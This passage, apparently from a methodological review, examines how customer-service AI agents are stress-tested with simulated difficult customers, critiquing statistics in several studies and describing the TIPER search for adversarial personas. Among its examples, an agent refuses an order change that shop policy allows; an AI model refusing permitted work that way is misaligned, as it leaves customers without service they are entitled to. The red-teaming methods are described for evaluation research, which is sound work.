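The demographic categories allow 6 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 11,520 combinations. Twelve traits with three levels each allow 3¹² = 531,441, and five emotional states allow 3⁵ = 243. With four phrasings, the total is:

$$11{,}520 \times 531{,}441 \times 243 \times 4 \approx 5.95 \times 10^{12}$$

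The 64,698 conversations cover at most about one in 92 million of these 5.95 trillion configurations, even before counting scenarios. They cluster around the eight profiles, so each cell of the published grid averages over many slightly different customers, and most of the scenario space is far from any customer in the test.

### What the grid shows

In the largest set, the agent achieved the goal in 51.2% of conversations with budget-conscious customers and 67.0% of those with "tier-1" customers, who are knowledgeable and cooperative. The rates for the other profiles fall between these two. Khedar and colleagues report at least 400 conversations per profile. With exactly 400 each, the 15.8-point gap would have a standard error of 3.4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance if the conversations are independent.

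The paper reports results by phrasing for only three of the eight profiles. The table gives success rates, not failure rates. The averages at the edges are not in the original and give every cell equal weight.

| | Simple | Medium | Complex | Vague | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech-savvy | 72.1 | 68.3 | 61.5 | 54.8 | 64.2 |
| Budget-conscious | 58.4 | 53.7 | 47.2 | 39.1 | 49.6 |
| Error-prone | 61.2 | 56.8 | 48.9 | 36.5 | 50.9 |
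| Average | 63.9 | 59.6 | 52.5 | 43.5 | 54.9 |

The agent failed 63.5% of the time when error-prone customers made vague requests, which would be the darkest cell on a failure map. Vague requests are the hardest for every profile. Khedar and colleagues put the drop from simple to vague requests at 15 to 18 points for each profile, but their table gives 17.3 points for tech-savvy customers, 19.3 for budget-conscious ones and 24.7 for error-prone ones. Only the first is in the stated range. The largest drop is well outside it and fits worst with their claim that the effects of profile and way of asking add.

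The four cells in the budget-conscious row average 49.6%, but the overall figure for that profile is 51.2%. Khedar and colleagues don't explain the difference. Either simple requests were more common than vague ones, or the grid uses a different selection of conversations from the overall figure.

### Do the effects add up?

If the effects are additive, changing the phrasing costs every profile the same number of points. The prediction for a cell is then its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. For error-prone customers with vague requests, this gives 50.85 + 43.47 − 54.88 = 39.4%, compared with the observed 36.5%. The differences between observation and prediction for the whole table, in percentage points, are:

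| | Simple | Medium | Complex | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech-savvy | −1.1 | −0.6 | −0.3 | +2.0 |
| Budget-conscious | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Error-prone | +1.3 | +1.2 | +0.4 | −2.9 |

The fit is fairly good, but it looks a little better than it is because the unusual cell pulls its own row and column averages towards itself. Comparing two rows directly shows the departure more clearly. The gap between tech-savvy and error-prone customers is 10.9 points for simple requests, 11.5 for medium, 12.6 for complex and 18.3 for vague. Khedar and colleagues call this gap roughly constant, although it is two-thirds larger for vague requests than for simple ones. The gap between tech-savvy and budget-conscious customers is closer to constant, ranging from 13.7 to 15.7 points.

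Whether the 7.4-point widening from 10.9 to 18.3 is real depends on how many conversations are in each cell. With *n* conversations in each, the standard error of the widening is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.721 \times 0.279 + 0.612 \times 0.388 + 0.548 \times 0.452 + 0.365 \times 0.635}{n}} = \frac{0.958}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 100 conversations per cell, the standard error is 9.6 points, so the widening would be compatible with additive effects and also with an interaction three times as large. With 1,500 per cell, the standard error falls to 2.5 points, a third of the widening.

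Khedar and colleagues don't give the cell counts. Their minimum of 400 conversations per profile would mean 100 per cell if the four phrasings were equally common. Splitting the largest set evenly among 8 profiles and 4 phrasings would give about 1,540 per cell. The widening becomes significant at the 5% level between these figures, at around 645 conversations per cell. Even 1,540 wouldn't be quite enough to establish an interaction, because testing the most striking gap after looking at the table too often finds one that isn't there. A test of all twelve cells together would need roughly 1,560 conversations in each to reject additivity, given differences of this size.

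*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) points out that an interaction between two two-level factors has twice the standard error of a main effect, which is the average effect of one factor. If the interaction is also half as large, it takes 4² = 16 times as much data to establish it equally well. Here the main effect of being error-prone rather than tech-savvy, averaged over simple and vague requests, is 14.6 points, and the interaction is 7.4, almost exactly half. With 100 conversations per cell, the main effect would be three standard errors from zero and the interaction less than one. A study can therefore have ample data to show that customers differ but far too little to show that their differences are the same for every phrasing. If such a study finds no interaction, that is only weak evidence that the effects of customer and phrasing simply add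 together.

The choice of scale matters here too. In the PayPal table, the odds of success with a tech-savvy customer are 1.64 times those with an error-prone one for simple requests, 1.64 for medium, 1.67 for complex and 2.11 for vague. On this scale, customer profile and phrasing are almost perfectly additive for the first three phrasings, and only vague requests depart from that pattern. Detecting the departure also takes more data, about 1,050 conversations per cell instead of 645.

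This result and its opposite are equally easy to explain. A vague request forces the agent to ask questions, and each question could give an error-prone customer another chance to supply a wrong detail, or it could bring the customer's errors to light.

Khedar and colleagues also confuse additivity with orthogonality when they treat additivity as proof that the profile and the phrasing are "genuinely orthogonal". The two are orthogonal by design, whatever the results are, because StateGen sets the phrasing independently of the profile. Independent settings can still interact strongly, just as two drugs that doctors assign by separate coin tosses can be dangerous in combination.

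### Did every customer meet the same scenarios?

A profile can look difficult because its customers were given harder problems. Suppose an agent achieves the goal in 80% of easy scenarios and 40% of hard ones, whoever the customer is. If 70% of one profile's conversations use easy scenarios, the agent scores 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68%. If 30% of another profile's conversations use them, it scores 52%. This 16-point gap is about as large as the one PayPal found, even though the profile has no effect in this example. The scenario mix is a confounder, a third factor that differs between the groups and also affects the outcome.

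Khedar and colleagues don't state whether all eight profiles met the same scenarios, and there are some signs that they didn't. They explain the "Curious" profile's middling results with the CRM assistant partly by noting that "Curious scenarios are harder than vanilla booking", which suggests that this profile had its own scenarios. According to their paper on StateGen, the system also checks each new scenario for "persona-intent fit". This check makes sense for training data, since a customer who knows nothing about payments is unlikely to ask for something highly technical, but it could give different profiles different tasks.

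Dividing the published conversation totals by the number of scenarios gives 158 in the largest set and 159 and 157 in the two CRM sets, so PayPal probably aimed for 160 per scenario and lost a few. A target of 160 would fit a balanced design, with five conversations for each of the 32 combinations of profile and phrasing. But every profile would then have had around 6,000 conversations in the largest set, and "at least 400" would be a strange understatement. The same target would also fit scenarios written for a single profile and run 160 times each. A profile with 480 conversations would then cover only three scenarios, and its success rate would mostly reflect how hard those three were.

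Scenarios affect the scores in PayPal's data. With the same eight profiles, the average mark for goal achievement was 5.26 out of 10 on the 77 scenarios of the larger CRM set and 4.38 on the 20 scenarios of the smaller one. Scenarios can also matter far more than personas. In *Measure what Matters* (2025), a study of how AI models with assigned personas respond to situational judgment tests, the scenario accounted for about 39% of the variance in responses and the persona for just under 4%. The study measured the models' choices, not an agent's success with customers, so the proportions may not carry over. But when scenarios account for ten times as much variance as personas, a slight imbalance in the mix of scenarios each persona faces can easily produce an apparent difference between personas.

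The same problem affects PayPal's test of the emotional settings. To isolate their effect, Khedar and colleagues compared one profile, the power user, in disputes and at checkout. In disputes, the customer pushed back in 23% more turns and conversations lasted 1.4 turns longer. But a dispute differs from a checkout in much more than the customer's mood, and customers may push back more because there is more to argue about. To separate the effect of mood from that of the task, PayPal would have to run the same disputes with and without the emotional shifts.

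The drops of 17 to 25 points between phrasings are better evidence of a real effect than the 15.8-point spread between profiles. StateGen chooses the phrasing separately for each conversation and independently of the profile, so a profile's vague requests should involve roughly the same scenarios as its simple ones. The widening gap could still come from differences in scenarios. If vagueness does more harm in hard scenarios, and error-prone customers met more of those, the grid would show an interaction between profile and phrasing even if none existed.

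Evaluators can prevent this by giving every persona the same scenarios. This works best with personas that make sense in every scenario. *Back in Style* (2026), a study of how faithfully simulated customers keep to their personas, has eight that are meant to be plausible in five service industries. If the conversations have already happened, evaluators can compare profiles within each scenario and average the differences. In the invented example, both profiles would score 80% in easy scenarios and 40% in hard ones, so the gap would disappear. PayPal could do this without running new conversations, because StateGen saves the scenario, profile and phrasing with each one. PayPal could also get the missing cell counts from these records.

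### Is the spread an artefact?

Khedar and colleagues write that the spread between profiles "is not an artifact of the generator", because competent and cooperative people are also easier to serve in real life. That is plausible, but a simulator could exaggerate a real difference or reproduce it for the wrong reasons. They compare the results with production but give no production figures. In their list of limitations, they acknowledge that separating difficult customers from simulator artefacts would require a human assessment of how realistic the simulated customers are, which they "have not yet conducted". PayPal has also not yet compared the judge's marks with human ratings.

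Vague customers are a likely source of artefacts. In the persona paper, the ban on specialist vocabulary applies to the opening message, whereas the StateGen paper describes the phrasing setting as controlling every turn, and the customer never names their intent. A real bank customer with an account problem will usually explain it when asked. A simulated customer who remains vague could use up the ten turns before even a good agent had a fair chance to help, and the darkest column of the grid would then partly measure the simulator's failure to answer as a real customer would.

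*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026), from another PayPal team, reports how often simulated users cause failures. The team ran a separate benchmark of 51 test scenarios, ten times each, and had the judge attribute each failure to either the agent or the user. User errors caused 3.55% of conversations to fail with an efficient "power" user, 5.14% with a confused one and 5.50% with an ambiguous one. The simulated user also contradicted its instructions or the conversation more often when playing a harder persona, in 2.75% of conversations for the ambiguous user compared with 0.67% for the power user.

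These figures offer some support for Khedar and colleagues. A difference of about 2 points in user errors is much smaller than a 15.8-point spread between profiles, and with around 510 conversations per persona it could be due to chance. But Chuang and colleagues, who used different personas and carefully specified scenarios, found that removing facts from a scenario made the simulated user invent more. Their human check covered only 50 conversations. At a rate of 0.67%, a sample that size would most likely contain no invented facts, so it can't show how reliably the judge catches them.

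The choice of models can also shift the results. When Chuang and colleagues changed the model behind the simulators and used a different one as the judge, the success rates of five agents fell by 5 to 12 points, although the order of the agents stayed the same. A judge that is stricter when the customer sounds dissatisfied would widen the gaps between customer profiles, while one that is equally strict with everyone would not change them. The customer's tone could affect the judge in the persona study, which reads the whole conversation. None of that judge's eight marks covers the customer's own mistakes, so nobody can tell how much of the 63.5% failure rate for error-prone customers with vague requests is due to the agent.

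## τ-Trait and TIPER: difficult customers in customer-service tests

Researchers who extended τ-bench wanted simulated customers who were difficult but still possible to help, so they also had to separate the agent's failures from the customer's.

### Easy and hard customers in τ²-bench

*τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer has a faulty phone and tools for checking and changing its settings. The agent has to talk the customer through the repair, for example by asking them to turn off airplane mode. Each of the 114 tasks combines two to nine faults.

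Each task is randomly assigned an easy persona, a hard persona or no persona. The easy persona is a 41-year-old office administrator who is patient, knows the basics of a smartphone and reports back on each step. The hard one is a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered, doesn't know terms like "VPN" and shares information only when asked. The four agents tended to do better with the administrator than with the librarian. With no persona, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

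Barres and colleagues conclude that developers should test with well-defined personas. But each task had only one persona, so the librarian's tasks were different from the administrator's. Tasks also vary a lot in difficulty, and two of the agents almost never succeeded when a repair took more than seven actions. The surprising result for customers with no persona could therefore mean that they got harder tasks. The difference between two personas would also have a 95% margin of about ±18 points, assuming 38 tasks per setting, four runs per task, a success rate near 50%, and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task.

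The more lasting contribution was a method for checking the simulated customer. Two annotators read each conversation in a sample and marked the customer's errors as either task-critical or benign, where benign errors still let the agent complete the task. Task-critical errors occurred in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of telecom ones. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to the simulated phone, which limits what the customer can do and report.

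### Making a customer impatient from the inside

A written persona only works if the model playing the customer stays in character. In *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*, He, Kumar and colleagues (2025) instead changed the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every piece of text.

To find the activations that correspond to impatience, they took pairs of replies with the same meaning, one more impatient than the other. They averaged the activations over each reply, subtracted the calmer reply's average from the impatient one's, and then averaged these differences over all *n* pairs:

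$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\bar h_i^{\text{impatient}} - \bar h_i^{\text{calm}}\right), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Differences in topic and wording should largely cancel out, leaving a direction *v* that represents impatience. The method adds α times *v* to the model's activations *h* while the model writes the customer's messages. A larger α makes the customer more impatient, and adding the directions for two traits gives a customer with both. For each trait, five annotators chose the layer where the effect was most obvious.

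He et al. compared this method with written personas and two kinds of fine-tuning, using 240 conversations per method. They report that it beat the next best method by 19.8% at keeping the trait steady through a long conversation. Steadiness matters in a failure map because a row labelled "impatient" is misleading if the customer calms down after three messages.

The resulting benchmark, τ-Trait, has four traits (impatience, confusion, scepticism and incoherence) and four domains (airline, retail, telecom and telehealth), which gives 16 trait-domain cells per agent. In the October 2025 version of the paper, average performance fell by 2% to 30% across frontier models of the time. In the airline and retail domains, the largest drops were 35% for GPT-4o, 46% for Kimi-K2 and 17% for GLM-4.5. These are the worst results for each model, so the drops would probably be smaller on fresh runs.

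### What spoiled conversations do to a dark cell

In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked 872 τ-Trait conversations, 218 for each trait, against the τ²-bench standard. They found that the simulated customer made task-critical errors in 244 of them (28.0%).

| Trait | Conversations with a task-critical error | Contradicted the task | Broke the conversation | Made up or misstated facts |
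|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scepticism | 68 (31.2%) | 35 | 31 | 15 |
| Incoherence | 65 (29.8%) | 43 | 30 | 6 |
| Impatience | 56 (25.7%) | 46 | 9 | 4 |
| Confusion | 55 (25.2%) | 32 | 24 | 2 |

A conversation can have more than one kind of error. Under the customer-service rules, a customer who asks to exchange a lamp but forgets to mention a second item is behaving normally, but one who says the lamp is the only item has contradicted the task. Errors that break the conversation include gibberish, endless loops and speaking for the agent. The differences between the four traits' overall error rates could be due to chance, but the low number of broken conversations with impatient customers is very unlikely to be.

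Suppose a cell shows 50 failures in 100 conversations and the customer spoiled 28 of the 100. If all 28 ended in failure, the agent failed 22 of the 72 valid conversations, or 31%. If the spoiled conversations failed as often as the rest, the agent's failure rate in valid conversations is still 50%. Xie and colleagues don't report how many of the 244 conversations failed, so nobody can use their audit to correct the published τ-Trait results.

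Spoiled conversations can also create an apparent drop in performance where the agent has no weakness. Suppose an agent fails 20% of valid conversations with every kind of customer. If an ordinary simulated customer spoils 13% of conversations and all of these count as failures, the map shows a failure rate of 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.20 = 30%. With a customer who spoils 28%, the rate is 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.20 = 42%. The second customer's cell is 12 points darker, although the agent serves both customers equally well. The 13% and 28% figures come from different audits, so the comparison is rough, but a drop of that size is well within the range that He and colleagues reported.

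### How TIPER searches for a difficult customer

Xie and colleagues' own method, TIPER, looks for a persona that makes a particular agent fail without spoiling the task. They call this second requirement task integrity. The search works on separate sets of tasks for inventing personas, choosing among them and testing the final choice. In Telecom, for example, these sets have 30, 30 and 54 tasks. Starting from the benchmark's ordinary customer, it repeats the following steps for 15 rounds:

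1. Run an existing persona on a small batch of tasks, usually ten. A language model (GPT-5.5) reads the conversations, looks for a weakness in the agent and rewrites part of the persona to exploit it.
2. Screen the new text before running it. A smaller model rejects personas that are unnatural, refer to one specific task or tell the customer to lie. A similarity check removes near-copies of earlier personas.
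3. Run the new persona on the same batch. It goes further only if the agent scores lower than with the persona it came from.
4. Run it on the whole set of tasks for choosing personas. Two judge models read the failed conversations, and the search rejects the persona if more than 5% of them contain a task-critical error.
5. Compare the surviving personas task by task, and keep up to three that expose different failures.

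When a persona fails one of the checks, the model that wrote it gets the reason and tries again, up to eight times per round.

The last step compares personas using Pareto dominance. One persona dominates another if the agent scores no higher with it on any task and lower on at least one. If one persona makes the agent fail tasks 1 and 2 and another makes it fail task 3, neither dominates, so both can stay, although the first causes more failures. With 30 tasks, few personas will dominate another, so much of the selection comes from the limit of three, which keeps the personas with the lowest average scores.

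After the last round, the persona with the lowest average score is run three times on each test task. Neither the search nor the final choice of persona uses these tasks, so the test scores aren't subject to the regression to the mean that affects cells picked for being dark.

The aim of the search, in symbols, is to find the persona *p* that solves:

$$\max_p \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[J_i(p_0) - J_i(p)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(p) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

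Here *J*ᵢ(*p*) is the agent's expected score on task *i* in valid conversations with persona *p*, and *p*₀ is the ordinary customer. The term ρ(*p*) is the share of conversations, averaged over all *N* tasks, in which the customer preserves the task's goal, facts and limits. TIPER searches for the largest average drop in the agent's score among personas that make at most a small share ε of conversations invalid.

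The search only approximates this. Its 5% limit applies to failed conversations, where task-critical errors should be more common. If the agent fails fewer than 20 conversations, a single spoiled one is enough to reject the persona.

Deciding when difficult behaviour becomes unfair is partly a matter of judgment. In one coding task, the customer wants a function that describes the weather using exact cutoffs for temperature and wind speed. The agent asks about the units, the cutoffs and the output format in one message. The persona answers only the first part of such questions, so the customer says that nobody specified the units and that a simple phrase will do. The agent makes up its own cutoffs and fails. Xie and colleagues count this as the agent's error, because the persona would have answered if the agent had asked about the cutoffs again. One could object that a person with exact cutoffs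 in mind would normally mention them when asked.

In a more clear-cut retail example, the customer wants a new delivery address and a different laptop on one order and a different watch on another. The ordinary customer asks for everything early on, and the agent makes all the changes. TIPER's customer brings up one request at a time but confirms a complete and correct summary before the agent acts. The agent then refuses to change both the address and the laptop, although the shop's policy allows it.

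### Lower scores everywhere, with some wide margins

The main measure, avg@3, averages the scores of the valid runs among three attempts at each task, then averages across tasks. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, avg@3 fell in all 12 settings, by 5.8 to 33.7 points. The first four settings are from τ³-bench, which combines the older τ-bench domains with banking tasks. Math, Database and Actions are from Lost-in-Conversation, where the customer reveals the problem piece by piece. Coding is from ColBench, and the last four are from VitaBench, which tests agents in everyday services.

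| Setting | Test tasks | Ordinary customer | TIPER customer | Drop | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 54 | 81.5 | 56.2 | 25.3 | 12.3 to 38.9 |
| Banking | 57 | 33.3 | 27.5 | 5.8 | −8.2 to 19.9 |
| Retail | 54 | 78.4 | 71.6 | 6.8 | −5.6 to 19.8 |
| Airline | 50 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 10.0 | −7.2 to 27.8 |
| Math | 43 | 89.9 | 56.2 | 33.7 | 21.1 to 46.1 |
| Database | 47 | 65.2 | 50.4 | 14.8 | 4.3 to 25.5 |
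| Actions | 45 | 52.6 | 40.0 | 12.6 | 5.2 to 20.7 |
| Coding | 50 | 44.6 | 27.2 | 17.4 | 7.0 to 28.6 |
| Delivery | 40 | 66.7 | 41.7 | 25.0 | 15.0 to 35.0 |
| In-store | 40 | 76.7 | 66.7 | 10.0 | 0.0 to 20.8 |
| Online travel | 40 | 51.7 | 34.2 | 17.5 | 6.7 to 28.3 |
| Cross-domain | 40 | 54.2 | 34.2 | 20.0 | 6.7 to 32.5 |

If the personas had no effect, all 12 scores would fall only about once in 4,000 times (0.5¹²), so TIPER does find harder customers in general. The evidence for individual settings is weaker, because the intervals for Banking, Retail and Airline include zero and the one for In-store ends at zero. Of the four τ³-bench domains, only Telecom has a clear drop.

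Xie and colleagues also report pass^k, but they define it as the share of tasks with at least *k* successes in three valid runs. Their pass^1 is therefore looser than Yao and colleagues' original, which equals the average success rate. The two definitions agree on pass^3, which requires all three runs to succeed. GPT-5.4's pass^3 fell from 70.4% to 35.2% in Telecom.

They then repeated the search for six other agents in four of the domains. Counting GPT-5.4, scores fell in all 28 pairings of agent and domain, with a median drop of 22.9 points. The entries below are drops in avg@3, and italics mark those whose 95% interval includes zero.

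| Agent | Telecom | Coding | Math | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25.3 | 17.4 | 33.7 | 25.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 25.3 | 18.6 | *0.8* | *7.5* |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.4 | 27.8 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13.0 | 27.6 | *7.8* | 21.6 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 37.0 | *3.8* | *7.8* | 27.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 39.5 | *7.6* | *13.9* | 24.2 |
| Muse Glimmer | 31.5 | 18.2 | *10.9* | 25.9 |

TIPER ran a new search for each pairing, so each cell in what looks like a failure map has its own persona. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 lost the same amount in Telecom, but in Math GPT-5.4 lost 33.7 points and GLM-5.2 lost almost nothing. GLM-5.2 may be more robust in Math, or the search may have failed to find its weakness. Testing GLM-5.2 with the persona that worked against GPT-5.4 would help distinguish these explanations, but the published comparison doesn't include that test.

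### Were the failures the agent's fault?

Before scoring, Xie and colleagues removed every conversation in which either judge model found a task-critical error. The instructions for the τ³-bench judges treat a false alarm as far more damaging than a miss, which could let spoiled conversations through. To check, annotators read 150 failures that the judges had accepted, 30 from each of five domains, without seeing the judges' verdicts. They found 148 valid, one invalid and one uncertain. In 143, they also identified a specific mistake by the agent and a better choice it could have made at that point.

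This is good evidence that few spoiled conversations remained among the accepted failures, but it doesn't show that the judges were right about the conversations they removed. The persona also didn't necessarily cause the agent's mistakes, because the agent makes mistakes with ordinary customers too. In Banking, GPT-5.4 fell short of a perfect score by an average of 66.7 points with the ordinary customer and 72.5 with TIPER's, so about 92% of the shortfall with TIPER's customer (66.7/72.5) was already present with the ordinary one. In Telecom the figure is 42% (18.5/43.8), so the persona accounts for much more of the shortfall there.

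Removing the integrity check from the search made the final persona less harmful. In Telecom, GPT-5.4's drop shrank from 25.3 points to 10.5 without the check, and to 4.3 without the text screening. Xie and colleagues suggest that personas which cheat or rely on details of particular tasks don't carry over to new ones, even though a search with fewer rules should find more ways to make the agent fail. The scoring could also contribute, because the search counts a spoiled conversation as a success for the persona but the final scoring discards it, so a persona that succeeds by cheating loses its advantage.

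### Reading the comparison of behaviours as a map

Xie and colleagues also compared TIPER with four fixed behaviours from *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025). These customers express impatience, go off on tangents, write incomplete messages or ask for services that don't exist. The results for these behaviours are closer to an ordinary failure map than TIPER's, because each behaviour stays the same across domains and agents. The table gives the change in avg@3 for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DS), so negative numbers mean more failures.

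| Customer | Telecom GPT | Telecom DS | Airline GPT | Airline DS | Retail GPT | Retail DS | Delivery GPT | Delivery DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | −6.2 | +0.6 | −9.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.6 | −9.2 | +3.3 |
| Tangential | −14.2 | −10.2 | −2.0 | +6.7 | +6.2 | −0.6 | −5.8 | −3.3 |
| Fragmentary | −5.6 | −3.1 | −1.3 | +3.3 | +4.9 | −1.2 | −5.8 | −7.5 |
| Asks for unavailable services | +2.5 | +3.7 | −5.3 | +10.0 | +4.3 | 0.0 | −9.2 | −0.8 |
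| TIPER | −25.3 | −13.0 | −10.0 | −6.7 | −6.8 | −9.9 | −25.0 | −21.6 |

In 11 of the 32 cells with fixed behaviours, the agent appears to score higher with the difficult customer. Xie and colleagues give no intervals for these cells, so readers have to estimate from the task counts how large a change chance could produce.

Telecom has 54 test tasks with three runs each, or 162 runs. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so they are worth about 81 independent runs. GPT-5.4 scored 81.5% with the ordinary customer and 67.3% with the tangential one. The 95% margin for the difference is:

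$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.815 \times 0.185 + 0.673 \times 0.327}{81}} = 0.133$$

The drop of 14.2 points is therefore slightly larger than its margin of 13.3, while DeepSeek's drop of 10.2 with the same customer is within its margin of 10.7. The same kind of calculation gives margins of roughly 12 to 17 points in the other domains, and none of the remaining fixed-behaviour cells exceeds them. The smallest changes, 0.6 points in Telecom or Retail, each amount to one conversation in 162.

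These margins treat the two conditions as separate samples. Comparing the same tasks under both customers could cut the margins to about 7 points if the behaviour affects all tasks equally, and DeepSeek's 10-point rise in Airline would then exceed them. Even so, chance would push one or two of 32 cells past a 95% margin. A Bonferroni correction raises the Telecom margin from 13.3 to about 21 points, and even the drop with the tangential customer falls within it. Both agents did worse with that customer in Telecom, so it would be the best one to test again on new tasks.

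The drops TIPER caused in Telecom and Delivery with GPT-5.4 exceed even that stricter margin. Its advantage over the fixed behaviours is less certain elsewhere. In Airline, GPT-5.4 lost 10.0 points with TIPER's customer and 9.0 with the emotional one, a difference of one or two conversations in 150.

The comparison also includes a persona generator from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026). Xie and colleagues changed its goal from producing varied, humanlike customers to making the agent fail. Its largest effect was in Delivery with DeepSeek, where it lowered the score by 13.3 points, compared with 21.6 for TIPER. Xie and colleagues caution that the two methods differ in other ways too, since the generator writes a new persona for every test task while TIPER uses one for all of them.

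Among failed conversations, the share with a task-critical error was at most 2.5% for TIPER and as high as 21.4% for other customers. This comparison also needs care, because the shares depend on how many conversations failed. The highest figure comes from DeepSeek with the emotional customer in Telecom, where the agent failed only about 14 of 162 conversations, so three with a task-critical error are enough to produce 21.4%. With TIPER's customer there were roughly 36 failures, and three such conversations would have produced a rate of 8%.

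### When another model plays the customer

GPT-5.4 played the customer throughout the search. To find out how much this mattered, Xie and colleagues had two other models play the finished personas with the same agent. They compared each model's difficult customer with an ordinary customer played by the same model, so a general difference between simulators can't explain the results.

| Model playing the customer | Drop in Telecom | Drop in Delivery |
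|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25.3 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.3 | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

In Telecom, either replacement removed more than four-fifths of the effect. If the margin of error for each drop is about 13 points, the margin for the difference between two drops is about 19, so a change of 20 or 21 points is probably more than chance. The remaining drops of 4.3 and 4.9 points are too small to distinguish from zero. In Delivery, the reduction with Claude Sonnet 5 is also hard to explain by chance, but the reduction with DeepSeek could be chance.

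The other models may have played the persona less faithfully, which Xie and colleagues didn't measure. If so, the persona describes a customer who really is difficult, but the replacement models soften it. Or the search may have found wording that brings out a habit peculiar to GPT-5.4 as a customer, since the search kept whatever worked with that model. The weakness might then rarely appear with anyone else. Whether the simulated customers resemble real ones is a separate question, but a cell that changes this much with the simulator doesn't describe the agent alone.

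Even when simulated customers aren't meant to be difficult, an agent's success rate can depend on which model plays them. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found in *Lost in Simulation* that the choice of model changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 points on τ-bench's retail tasks. That is as large as most of the changes in the table of fixed behaviours.

Evaluators can test for this by rerunning each dark cell with a second model playing both the difficult customer and an ordinary one. If the cell stays dark, the agent probably has a weakness that doesn't depend on which model plays the customer. If it turns pale, they should read the customer's messages before changing the agent. Rerunning a Telecom cell with both customers takes 2 × 54 × 3 = 324 conversations, while a search can use well over 1,000.

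### From the customer's behaviour to the agent's mistake

To describe what goes wrong, Xie and colleagues collected 139 pairs of conversations with GPT-5.4 from the eight domains of τ³-bench and VitaBench. In each pair, the agent completed a task with the ordinary customer and failed the same task with TIPER's. Two judges labelled the customer's behaviour and the agent's mistake separately, and the researchers kept only the labels the judges agreed on.

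In τ³-bench, the most common customer behaviours were giving too little information (28.1% of the labels shown), adding requests one at a time (21.9%) and insisting on one small step at a time (20.8%). In VitaBench, adding requests one at a time made up 54.9%. When customers did this, the agent often settled on an option before considering all of them, or wrongly assumed that a tool was unavailable. When customers gave little information or left the agent's wrong guesses uncorrected, the agent often trusted a customer's report without checking it.

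Xie and colleagues call these links between customer behaviours and agent mistakes associations, not causes, because the same behaviour appears with several mistakes and vice versa. A persona also combines many behaviours, so if an agent fails with a terse customer who adds requests late, it could be reacting to either habit.

Some of the 139 pairs could also be due to chance. Suppose an agent has a 75% chance of completing a task with either customer. It will succeed with the ordinary customer and fail with the difficult one 19% of the time (0.75 × 0.25), even though the persona makes no difference. The reverse will happen just as often, but the pairs include only cases where the ordinary customer did better. They also leave out conversations in which a customer behaved the same way and the agent succeeded, so nobody can use them to calculate how much a behaviour raises the risk of failure.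 To show that withholding information causes an agent to trust unchecked reports, evaluators would need to run the same tasks many times with and without the instruction to withhold it, changing nothing else.

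## Checking simulated users against real people

Rerunning a dark cell with a second simulator shows whether the result depends on one model, but both models may differ from real customers in the same way. Three studies from 2026 therefore compared simulated users with people. In two, people did the same tasks as the simulators. The third compared simulated replies with replies from customers deciding whether to spend their own money.

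Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. They aimed for about 40 people per group, and each person did four tasks in a chat window. The agent was always GPT-4o, chosen because it came out before the benchmark, so the tasks couldn't have been in its training data. GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and was already old when the study appeared in January 2026, so its success rates are a poor guide to today's agents, but the study is still a useful test of the method.

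To get a range of difficulty, they first ran the retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. A task can succeed in zero to five of five runs, which gives six levels from 0% to 100%, and they picked three tasks from each level. They then measured how far people's results were from the simulated ones with a calibration error:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i \left| s_i^{\text{people}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|$$

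Here *s*ᵢ is the agent's success rate at level *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. An error of 0 would mean the agent did equally well with people and simulated users at every level.

For American participants the error was 15.1 points. The largest gaps were at the 0% level, where the agent succeeded with 30.8% of people, and the 60% level, where it succeeded with 39.0%. If all levels have equal weight, these two contribute (30.8 + 21.0)/6 = 8.6 of the 15.1 points. The overall success rates were much closer, at 45.2% with people and 50.0% with simulated users, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average.

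### Were the hardest tasks really so hard?

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make agents look worse than they are on the hardest tasks. But they chose those tasks using the same five runs that produced the 0% success rate. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five runs a third of the time, so some of the tasks probably scored 0% by chance, just as some cells in a failure map are dark by chance. They don't report rerunning the 18 tasks under the same conditions. The reruns they do report changed the simulated customer's instructions, once to make it less polite and once to give it a name and a city.

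The single-try and eight-try success rates that Yao and colleagues reported for GPT-4o, about 61% and 25%, allow a rough estimate of what an unchanged rerun would have shown. A beta distribution that reproduces both figures has parameters of about 0.84 and 0.53. For a task with *c* successes in five runs, the expected success rate in further runs is then:

$$\frac{0.84 + c}{0.84 + 0.53 + 5}$$

| Success rate in the first five runs | Expected rate in new runs |
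|---|---|
| 0% | 13% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 40% | 45% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 100% | 92% |

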